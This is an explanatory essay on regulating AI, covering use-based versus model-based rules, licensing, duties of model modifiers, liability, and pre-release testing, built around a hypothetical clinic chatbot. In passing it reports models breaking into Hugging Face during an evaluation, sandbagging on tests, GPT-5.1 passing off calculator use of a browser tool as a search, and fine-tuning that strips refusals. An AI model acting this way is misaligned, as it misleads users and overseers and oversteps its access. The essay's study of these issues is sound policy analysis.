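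Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with transport, where a crash is plain to see and investigators can usually trace its cause. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media feed algorithms have done, and regulators have acted slowly. The clinic's chatbot could fail in either way. If a child went to hospital after a wrong dose, investigators would have a medical record and a saved conversation. If the chatbot made thousands of patients slightly less likely to book an appointment, no single case would look unusual, and a regulator would have to compare large groups of patients to find the effect.

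In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object to relying on old laws at all. They compare it to patching a badly built program, where each new patch makes the next one harder. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency for technology instead. They also think rules for a few frontier AI companies may be necessary but would leave out the markets in data, cloud computing and search that those companies depend on.

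### Strict rules on uses, or few rules of any kind

People who want opposite things use the slogan "regulate uses, not models". Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Willison (2024), wants to regulate high-risk uses such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. The AI Now Institute would go further. It calls pre-market approval potentially the most powerful point at which a regulator can act, since a company that can't sell without permission has a strong incentive to cooperate, and it wants penalties large enough to matter to the world's biggest companies. Khan sees existing law as a starting point, but she also asks Congress to consider requiring tests of advanced systems and breaking up the largest AI companies.

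The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, favors much lighter regulation. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, it argues that when someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't restrict the making of hammers. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees possible benefits in a federal AI law, but only if it replaces the various state laws. Under the AI Now Institute's approach, the chatbot might need a trial before the clinic could offer it to patients, while under a16z's, the clinic could offer it immediately and face a lawsuit if a child came to harm.

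Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position. They think regulators are right to concentrate on use, but they also support transparency requirements for developers, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell points out that their case against aggressive safety laws doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose labeling a whole field "high-risk", because tasks within one field differ so much. In the clinic, such a label would put the same burden on a question about opening hours as on one about fever medicine.

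Rules on uses aren't necessarily lighter for developers either. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such rules can cost developers as much as rules on models, and often more, because expensive compliance puts customers off. They give the EU's AI Act and several state bills as examples. They propose regulating the few large companies that build the most advanced models, identified by a measure such as annual spending on AI research. This would also cover activities that involve no product, such as guarding trade secrets or watching for sabotage by employees.

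### Delay, large firms and free speech

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a rule that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, as drugs must be. The White House soon softened his statement. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) responds to Hassett by returning to an argument that Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023).

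The new essay begins with the harm caused by delays in approval. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed when an approved drug hurts people but seldom when patients die waiting for one, so they have a reason to be too cautious. The essay also compares the 10 to 15 years that a drug typically takes with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model stays current. That comparison is unfair, because the figure for drugs runs from discovery to registration and includes years of laboratory work and trials. Still, even a six-month review would take up about half the time that a model stays current.

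Approval might also help the companies it is meant to restrain. Large firms can pay for lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers often can't. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing can protect existing companies from competition. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a danger to safety. If only a few models win approval, more products will run on each, and a weakness in one model will expose every product built on it, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Supporters of approval cite the same dependence on shared weights as a reason to require it.

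How much this objection matters depends on which models need approval. A rule covering every foundation model could shut small developers out. A rule covering only frontier models would apply to perhaps five to ten American companies, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count, and these already spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on their systems. Even then, small firms that need no licence could be affected. If a regulator stopped a laboratory from publishing its weights, the clinic's contractor would have to rent a model through an API, probably from one of the same large companies.

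The objection about speech is specific to the United States. American courts rarely allow prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before publication, and the essay argues that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech looks very much like it. It cites no ruling on AI models. The nearest precedent in the debate is encryption software. The US government restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, before court rulings and executive action undid the restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

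A legislature could try to avoid this problem by requiring approval before a model is sold. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA's power over drugs applies when a company markets them, and suggests that a similar rule for AI might raise fewer First Amendment concerns. But a laboratory that gives its weights away sells nothing, so the rule could miss the models that are hardest to control after release.

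### The people a product regulator can't reach

Supporters of oversight at the model level reply, as Anderljung and colleagues did, that criminals ignore sector rules. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He called trying to regulate them one at a time a losing game of whac-a-mole, at least for the more extreme risks.

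A model can also cause harm before it becomes a product. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when there was no deployer to regulate. Khan believes prosecutors should use existing law against the executives responsible. Prosecution might make companies more careful next time, but it comes after the break-in.

The clinic example shows these limits too. If the trial traces the dosing error to the original weights, the six-person firm can add a table of doses, block questions about small children or switch to another model. Any of these could protect the clinic's patients, but not people who use other products built on the same weights. The health regulator could warn other clinics if it knew which of them used the same model. It would find it much harder to protect a father who asks a general chatbot the same question at home, since no clinic is involved and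 nobody sold him a medical product.

It also couldn't do much about a fraudster who downloads the same weights and writes to the clinic's patients, asking them to follow a link and confirm their insurance details. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They argue that it is far easier to spot a criminal from hundreds of requests on one account than from a single request. Their rule makes sense for API access but fails if the fraudster runs the model on his own computer.

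### Defending the places where attacks land

Supporters of regulating uses reply that society can stop the fraudster without controlling his model. Mail filters can catch his message, browsers can block the fake page, and the clinic can tell patients that it never asks for insurance details by email. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In biology, it would include screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work equally well whether the attacker used an unlicensed model, a stolen one or none.

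Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, programs called fuzzers have fed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to find flaws faster than any person could. Anyone, including attackers, could download them, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems and could fix what they found. The two researchers don't claim that such changes were painless. 15-year-olds could once take down major shopping sites and search engines.

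Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2026 essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's dangers make it an abnormal technology. They answer that well-funded adversaries can match the best models within months, and that keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer would require restrictions on open weights, then on API access, and perhaps on what researchers may publish. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, shares the fear of catastrophic misuse but also thinks a serious attempt to keep powerful models from spreading would fail and would damage freedom.

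A delay of a few months may still be worthwhile, depending on how defenders use the time. Narayanan and Kapoor say that voluntary tests before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They still oppose licensing, but this puts them closer to supporters of early checks than the title of their 2024 essay suggests.

Progress on resilience has been poor. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences, and they describe the US government's efforts so far as underwhelming. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. Relying on resilience also moves the cost from the companies that profit from AI to everyone else, and a clinic that can't afford a programmer is unlikely to hire a security team. Narayanan and Kapoor think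 developers should bear part of the cost but know of no legal tool that would make them. Computer security may also be a poor guide to biology, where defenders can't release a fix overnight.

Better defences also do nothing about the dosing error, because no attack caused it. Someone has to find the fault in the original weights, correct it and tell everyone who has built on them. The laboratory is best placed to make the correction, but it may not learn of the error unless the firm or clinic reports it.

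## The case for dividing duties between original developers and modifiers

The clinic may hear of a wrong dose the same evening, but only the laboratory can correct the original weights. Under a third view of regulation, each party's duties should therefore match what it knows and controls. Brown (2023) developed this idea for the Ada Lovelace Institute in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*. He suggests that a regulator consider what information each party can pass along the chain, who has the strongest incentive to address a risk, who can address it most effectively, and how far contracts can settle who is responsible for it.

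One of his precedents is a 1916 court case. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and one of its wheels collapsed. New York's highest court held that Buick should have tested the car's parts before selling it, even though another company had made the wheel. Buick could inspect the manufacturing, unlike the buyer or the dealer.

The precedent only partly fits the clinic's chatbot. The six-person firm is in Buick's position because it assembled a product from other people's components. But while the court expected "ordinary and simple tests" of a wheel, the firm cannot use a simple test to find out everything a foundation model learned about children's medicines. So some of the duty has to fall on the laboratory that developed the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about models that repeat sensitive training data, arguing that preventing this in the model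 itself is more reliable than asking every downstream developer to add a filter.

Under Brown's approach, the laboratory might have to test its model's medical answers, publish which age groups it covered and correct the weights when reports came in. The firm would test the chatbot with questions about toddlers. The clinic would keep reading the conversations and report wrong doses to the upstream developers. Somebody has to assign these jobs explicitly. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged possible harms but thought dealing with them was someone else's job.

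Brown also argues that a developer's responsibility should grow with its control over how others use the model. Taken literally, this would reward a laboratory for publishing its weights, because giving up control would also remove most of its duties. The obvious fix is to treat publication as a decision the laboratory controlled, and to hold it responsible for what it could have foreseen when it published.

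### How a modifier can undo rules on the laboratory

Suppose the law requires a laboratory to train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons. The laboratory complies, but someone else then removes the refusals by fine-tuning the model. If the law covers only the laboratory, the regulator has no rule to enforce against that person. Williams and colleagues regard this as a potentially major gap in laws aimed at upstream developers.

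A modifier can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of post-release enhancements, such as teaching a model to use a search engine. Most of them improved test scores more than using five times the training compute would have, and many improved them more than using twenty times the compute would have. A model below a legal compute threshold could therefore, once modified, perform like one well above it.

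Extending the same rules to everyone who modifies a model would create a different problem, because there are so many of them. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and adapting OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Downstream developers include students, hospitals, multinational companies and criminals. A regulator might ask each of them for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. But there may not be enough qualified people to write thousands of safety cases, and the regulator would struggle to read them all.

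Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which modifying a model had caused concrete harm. They suggest that causation is hard to prove, and that journalists who report on misuse seldom ask whether anyone had altered the model. Both explanations are plausible, but such harm may also have been rare.

### Three ways to deal with modifications

Williams and colleagues compare three policies, which a government could combine.

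| Policy | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers directly | Dangerous changes by anyone the regulator can identify, including changes to open weights | People who hide or ignore the rules, and changes outside the chosen criteria | Compliance work for many small firms, and a much larger job for the regulator |
| Require upstream developers to limit the risks of modification | Forbidden fine-tuning through an API, and customers with a record of abuse | Most changes to open weights, and dangers the developer didn't predict | Useful projects blocked, and closer surveillance of customers |
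| Rely on guidance and liability law | Careful firms that want advice, and harm that no rule foresaw | People who ignore the advice, and harm whose cause nobody can prove | Little for most firms, but losses for victims who can't win a case |

Direct rules could require a modifier to register, update the model's documentation, test the altered version, restore weakened safeguards and report incidents. Registration alone would at least show the regulator who is modifying which models. Deciding which modifiers to cover is hard. A threshold based on number of employees would be easy to apply but could exempt small companies doing dangerous work. A threshold based on the compute used for a modification would miss the removal of refusals, which takes very little compute. A rule could cover training on data about biological weapons, but such data is hard to separate from ordinary biology. The best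 criterion is probably how much more capable the model has become, but nobody can measure that until the modification is finished.

Rules on upstream developers keep the number of regulated companies small. A laboratory would have to test what others could turn its model into, vet customers who want to fine-tune it, cut off those who break the rules, and leave a safety margin in its own assessments for later changes. Several laboratories already do some of this. But a company could escape a badly written rule by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. Williams and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by regulating whoever has economic control of the work.

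A laboratory that faces penalties for its customers' changes may also ban fine-tuning. The clinic's contractor would then lose a useful tool despite having done nothing dangerous. A laboratory that publishes its weights can still test the model, document it and write a licence, but a licence won't deter a criminal.

Voluntary guidance costs the least of the three. It might advise the clinic's contractor to choose a model whose developer publishes technical documentation and accepts incident reports. A small firm could point to the guidance when it asks a large laboratory for information. Governments can use it to try out a requirement before making it compulsory. Courts might use it to decide what counts as reasonable care, so ignoring it could expose a firm to liability.

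### Whom the recommended test would cover

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance. They say any law that requires upstream developers to reduce the risks of their models should also require them to consider how others might modify those models. They also want governments to investigate whether modified models were involved in harmful incidents. If enough harm occurs despite the guidance and the upstream rules, they recommend giving some modifiers duties of their own.

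The paper sketches a test for deciding which modifiers to regulate. The test would cover a modifier only if the law already regulates the original model and the modifier either knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the upstream developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The compute threshold for modifiers might start at 10% of the threshold for original models, so if the law regulated original models at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for modifiers would be 10²⁵. Modifiers covered by the test would have to register and show either that the modification had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with the risk.

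The clinic's contractor would almost certainly fall outside this test, because it used only a few thousand questions and answers and left the refusals alone. Someone who deliberately strips out the refusals and posts the result under a false name would be covered, but the regulator would still have to find them. A firm that weakened the safeguards without noticing could also fall outside the test, because the test depends on what the modifier knew, and fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident.

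Another gap in the test is that it exempts all modifications of models that the law doesn't already regulate. Williams and colleagues accept that somebody might turn a fairly weak model into a dangerous one, but they want duties on modifiers to reinforce the existing rules without extending those rules to models that would otherwise escape oversight. That aim is reasonable, but the exemption means that even the largest improvements to small models would go unexamined.

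Their recommended order is sensible if governments can learn from incidents. An incident report would need to name the original model and describe what the modifier changed. Without such reports, a lack of documented harm would be weak evidence on whether modifiers need rules.

### What happens when someone alters a drug or an aircraft

Other industries also have products that one company makes and another changes. Williams and colleagues look at medicines, aviation, and chemicals and food.

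To sell a generic drug in the United States, a company must show the FDA that the drug has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original. In the EU and the UK, the maker of an approved drug only has to notify the regulator of a minor change but needs permission for one that could affect safety or quality. Under similar rules for AI, a modifier might have to show that its version still passes the original model's safety tests. But a generic manufacturer tries to make the same product, while a downstream developer fine-tunes a model to make it behave differently. There is also no measurement that shows two models are equally safe in the way that chemists can show two tablets contain the same compound.

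Aviation rules handle deliberate change better. A company that adds winglets to an approved aircraft to save fuel needs a supplemental type certificate. The regulator examines both the winglets and their effect on the whole aircraft. Minor changes get less scrutiny, and a fundamental redesign may need approval as a new aircraft. A health regulator could likewise check how the chatbot's fine-tuning, look-up program and original model work together. But the authorities can ground an aircraft, which has a registration number and an owner, whereas a downloaded copy of a model has neither and can run on any suitable computer.

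The rules for chemicals put more of the work on the supplier. In the EU, anyone selling certain ingredients for explosives must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. An API provider could do much the same with customers who want to fine-tune. The comparison does not hold for open weights, because a chemical supplier can check buyers at every sale, while someone who has downloaded a model can copy it for others at almost no cost.

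EU food businesses must record who supplied each product and which business they passed it to. If one ingredient is contaminated, investigators can follow these records to its source and to the other foods that contain it. This is the most useful precedent for the dosing error, where the harm is accidental and most of the parties would cooperate, whereas fraudsters would keep no such records. If the firm and others had recorded which version of the model they downloaded, a regulator could warn every clinic that relied on the same weights.

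### What a court would have to establish

Suppose the chatbot gives the mother the wrong dose, her two-year-old becomes seriously ill, and the family sues in England, where no special statute on AI liability applies. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how existing law treats unintended harm caused by AI. It concluded that English law can largely deal with such harm, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

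The taskforce begins with contracts. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that a laboratory may use its terms to exclude liability for what a customer does with its model and to make the customer responsible for testing. The child has signed no contract, so the family would probably sue for negligence. They would have to show that a defendant owed the child a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard, and thereby caused foreseeable harm.

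The clinic is the easiest party to sue because it offered the chatbot to its patients and stopped reading the conversations in the second month. It may also be unable to escape liability by blaming its suppliers. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, reports the taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that remains liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even when the developer was to blame. The trust can then seek a contribution from the developer. If a court treated the clinic the same way, the family could win without first working out which company made the mistake.

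Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains. The firm built a product for one narrow purpose, so it could easily have foreseen a question about a toddler's medicine. The laboratory has a better defence, because it could argue that nobody can foresee every use of a general model. The family would answer that everyone knows people ask chatbots about medicine, and that the laboratory had tested its model's medical answers only for adults.

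Causation is likely to be the hardest part. A defendant is usually liable only if the harm would not have happened but for something it did or failed to do, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. The original weights might contain the wrong dose while the look-up program also returns the wrong line of the medicines list. If either fault alone would have produced the same answer, the laboratory and the firm could each say that the child would have fallen ill anyway. When causes combine, English courts sometimes ask whether a defendant made a material contribution to the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce expanded its discussion of this in the final statement.

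To separate the causes, an expert would need the chatbot exactly as it was that evening, with its weights, prompt, scaffolding and medicines list. The expert could then correct one fault at a time and ask the mother's question repeatedly, since a model may answer differently on each run. Brown cites research calling for developers to keep dated snapshots of their systems for this purpose. A firm that holds the weights can keep a snapshot, but if the chatbot's firm had rented the model through an API, the provider might have replaced that version months before the trial.

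### Who ends up paying

If a court holds several parties responsible for the same injury, the family can generally recover the whole sum from any one of them. The clinic might pay and then be unable to recover a share from the others, because the firm has gone bankrupt and the laboratory's terms exclude the claim. Pinsent Masons quotes an early finding by the British government that businesses using AI may be "on the hook" for risks they can't fully understand, because those risks arise further up the chain.

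*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accidents to this problem. The party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost should bear the loss. If several parties can reduce it, each should bear some of the loss, because a party that bears none will spend too little on safety. The book finds that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately. The taskforce's confidence in English law doesn't contradict this, since a court can order someone to compensate the child without giving the laboratory any reason to correct its weights. Contracts don't reliably fill the gap. Brown points out that small businesses often can't negotiate with large suppliers, so the party with the least bargaining power may bear the loss even if another had more control.

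Liability law offers even less protection against deliberate misuse. Slaughter and May report that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for what a criminal does with its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) likewise argues that a developer's liability should shrink when someone further down the chain removes its safeguards. This is fair to the developer, but the victim then has to sue someone who may be anonymous and have no money.

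### After the EU dropped its liability proposal

The European Commission had tried to make such cases easier to prove. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output unless the defendant could show otherwise (Wiggin, a law firm, describes both provisions). That presumption could decide a case brought by a family that can't inspect the model.

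The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The technology industry had been pressing for simpler rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Members of one parliamentary committee still voted to continue working on liability. The Commission confirmed the withdrawal in August, and Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, wanted the AI Act fully in place before anyone rewrote the liability rules (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)). In December 2025 the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court. Claims based on fault therefore depend on each country's own law, as Baker McKenzie notes, so the rules of proof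 may differ between France and Germany, for example.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components. Under strict liability, the family wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It would still have to connect a defect to the child's illness, and a fault in the original weights may be no easier to distinguish from one in the fine-tuning. A study for the European Parliament had recommended replacing the AI proposal with a broader regulation on software liability.

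*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes easing the problem of proof by sharing liability among the companies in a chain. The proposal is based on the American law on cleaning up toxic waste, under which, in the paper's account, each contributor pays a share unless it can show that it shouldn't. The paper also cites the US fund for people injured by vaccines, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements that make no finding on whether the vaccine was to blame. A similar fund could pay for the child's treatment without a long dispute over weights and look-up programs. But if every laboratory contributed the same amount whatever its record, none would save money by testing its model on questions about toddlers. To reward such testing, the fund would have to charge more to companies whose models caused more injuries, which would bring back part of the argument over causation.

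## Can a model be tested before its uses are known?

Suppose the six-person firm collects the questions that patients phoned in to the clinic over the past year, draws 300 at random and has nurses mark the chatbot's answers. If all 300 are right, the firm can be about 95% confident that the chatbot gets fewer than 1 in 100 such questions wrong, because a worse chatbot would very probably have made at least one mistake. The conclusion holds only for questions like those in the sample. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as a measuring instrument. People usually use a benchmark score to infer how well a model will do on new examples drawn at random from the same source.

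The laboratory that trained the original model has no such source. People will ask its model about fever medicine, but also about tax, plumbing and poetry, through products nobody has built yet. The laboratory can test the model on a hundred thousand questions and still not know what share of future use they represent.

Its tests still have some value. Developers now publish dozens of benchmark scores with each release (Qwen3.5 had 40 for language alone), and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that these scores are far from independent. Its method predicts a new model's missing scores from the known ones, and the error shrinks quickly as more scores are known. So a laboratory can estimate a model's general level without a complete list of tasks. But the method only predicts test scores, and a model with an excellent average on medical tests can still give wrong answers about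 two-year-olds.

### Ability, behaviour and effects

Testers measure different things, and they can't measure all of them before release.

A capability test measures whether a model can do something, such as write a working computer virus, when testers try hard to get it to. A laboratory can run one before release. If the model succeeds, it has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or lacked a tool that someone will add later. Abilities can also appear suddenly from one model to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes some experiments in which models did worse in tests than elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging.

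A behavioural test measures what a model usually does, such as how often it gives a wrong dose. A laboratory can run this kind of test before release too, if it can produce realistic requests.

An effects test measures what happens to people, such as whether patients who use the chatbot get treatment in time. It requires real users in a specific setting. The firm could run a trial at the clinic before the launch, but the laboratory can run trials only for the uses it has thought of. For other uses, somebody has to collect the evidence after release.

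The international report describes an "evaluation gap" between test results before release and performance in real use. In one study it cites, researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

### Right once or right every time

Benchmarks usually credit a model for answering a question correctly once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how often models get easy questions right every time. They wrote 544 prompts, in families of four close variants, and ran them repeatedly on 18 models. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

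The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers counted a family of prompts as solved only if the model was consistently right across repeated runs and variants. For the worst of the 18 models, the share it could solve in several attempts was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved reliably.

Part of this fall comes from repetition alone, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each independent attempt gets four in a row only 89% of the time. But a clinic faces the same repetition, because hundreds of parents will ask about fever medicine, each in different words. A tester who asked once and got the right dose would have learned little.

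The study overstates how often models fail at easy things in general, because the Google researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. Such errors would matter less for a text-only chatbot, but the clinic's patients might well want to send a photograph of a rash.

### Good answers, poor results

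The best evidence on how test scores differ from effects in actual use comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had doctors write ten scenarios in which someone at home falls ill and must decide what to do, from staying in bed to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through the scenarios with one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or with whatever they would normally use, mostly an internet search.

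When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

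The transcripts help explain this. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. People also failed to pick out the correct suggestion when the model made one. Two users described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

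Neither of the tests without human participants would have predicted the result. The models' scores on matching questions from medical licensing exams were largely uncorrelated with how participants did, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while participants scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people and their results varied less.

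All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out an illness, so they may have tried less hard than a worried mother would. A regulator could still require this kind of trial before a launch, but the researchers could run theirs only because they had chosen a use to test.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical model, in heart disease. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, meaning statements the model had made up, in 6.5% of its responses. Doctors usually caught these, and doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall. The trial therefore supports using AMIE with a cardiologist in charge, but not using it alone. Such trials are rare. According to the paper, a 2025 review found no randomised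 trials of language models in cardiology.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI has had some success in predicting how a general model will behave. In its method, Deployment Simulation, the new model writes replies in real conversations that people had with earlier models. The researchers count how often the replies are bad in some specified way, then compare that rate with the rate in actual use after release.

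The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a test on about 1.3 million conversations and four models. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered forecasts in advance for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, including lying about the use of tools. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulating deployment predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). In the simulation, the models also showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as rarely as in real use, which removes a common reason to distrust tests.

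The forecasts of exact rates were rougher. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (The Daily Pac, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for the median error, a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of about ten. Assuming that the new model would behave like the last one gave a smaller error than the forecast in 3 of the 11 cases with large changes.

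One new kind of misbehaviour appeared in the period studied. GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to users as a search. OpenAI found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release.

This makes progress on the problem of unknown uses, because nobody has to list the uses if a record of them exists. It works best for a company that has such a record and expects the next model's users to resemble the last one's. Outsiders can try something similar with public data, since OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. In a sample of that size, a behaviour has to occur in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations for testers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each had one conversation a week, a fault that occurred once in a million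 conversations would affect 1,200 people every week. A laboratory that publishes its model's weights usually can't see how people use the copies, so it can't check its forecasts.

A good forecast for ChatGPT also wouldn't cover every product that runs on the same model. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and the chatbot's model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report on the employee, though he was only having a bad afternoon. Testing the language model alone would miss the problem, while testing the whole chatbot might reveal it but wouldn't show which part to change.

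### A thousand products, one fault

Testing a single product also can't show how likely many products are to fail together, which is the danger that supporters of early checks stress most.

Suppose 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of failing this year. Each could have a separate fault, or they could all run on the same model, in which case a single fault in its weights brings down either all of them or none.

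| | Separate, independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nothing fails | About 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 products fail | Less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

A regulator who tested any one product would find the same 1% risk in both worlds. To tell the two worlds apart, someone has to compare products or know what they are built on.

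A shared fault and separate faults are equally bad on average if each failure does the same damage regardless of what else fails. The shared fault does more harm when people would otherwise have relied on products that still worked. A mother who doubts the clinic's chatbot might check the dose with her pharmacy's, and a hospital might take patients whom a clinic has to turn away, but neither helps if the pharmacy and the hospital depend on the same weights as the clinic.

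Real products fall somewhere between the two columns, because each adds its own data, prompts and checks to the shared model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure where a group of products falls. It defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people get bad results from every system they deal with. The measure divides the actual rate of such total failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, 1% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual figure is 5%, the measure is 5.

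The first experiments used German credit records and US census data to test the effect of shared training data. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records from the same population. The two groups' error rates were nearly identical, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on how many failures models had in common. When the task was recognising earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch shared more failures than models built on the foundation model CLIP, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Fitting a simple classifier on top of a foundation model's unchanged weights consistently led to more shared failures than fine-tuning did. These models were small by today's standards, but the result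 is a reason not to assume that every product built on one model has all its faults.

### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

A clinic worried about this might buy its second opinion from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much protection that gives. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13% by chance.

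Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when their companies and designs differed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is. Some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting, to people as well as models. Kim and colleagues accept that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

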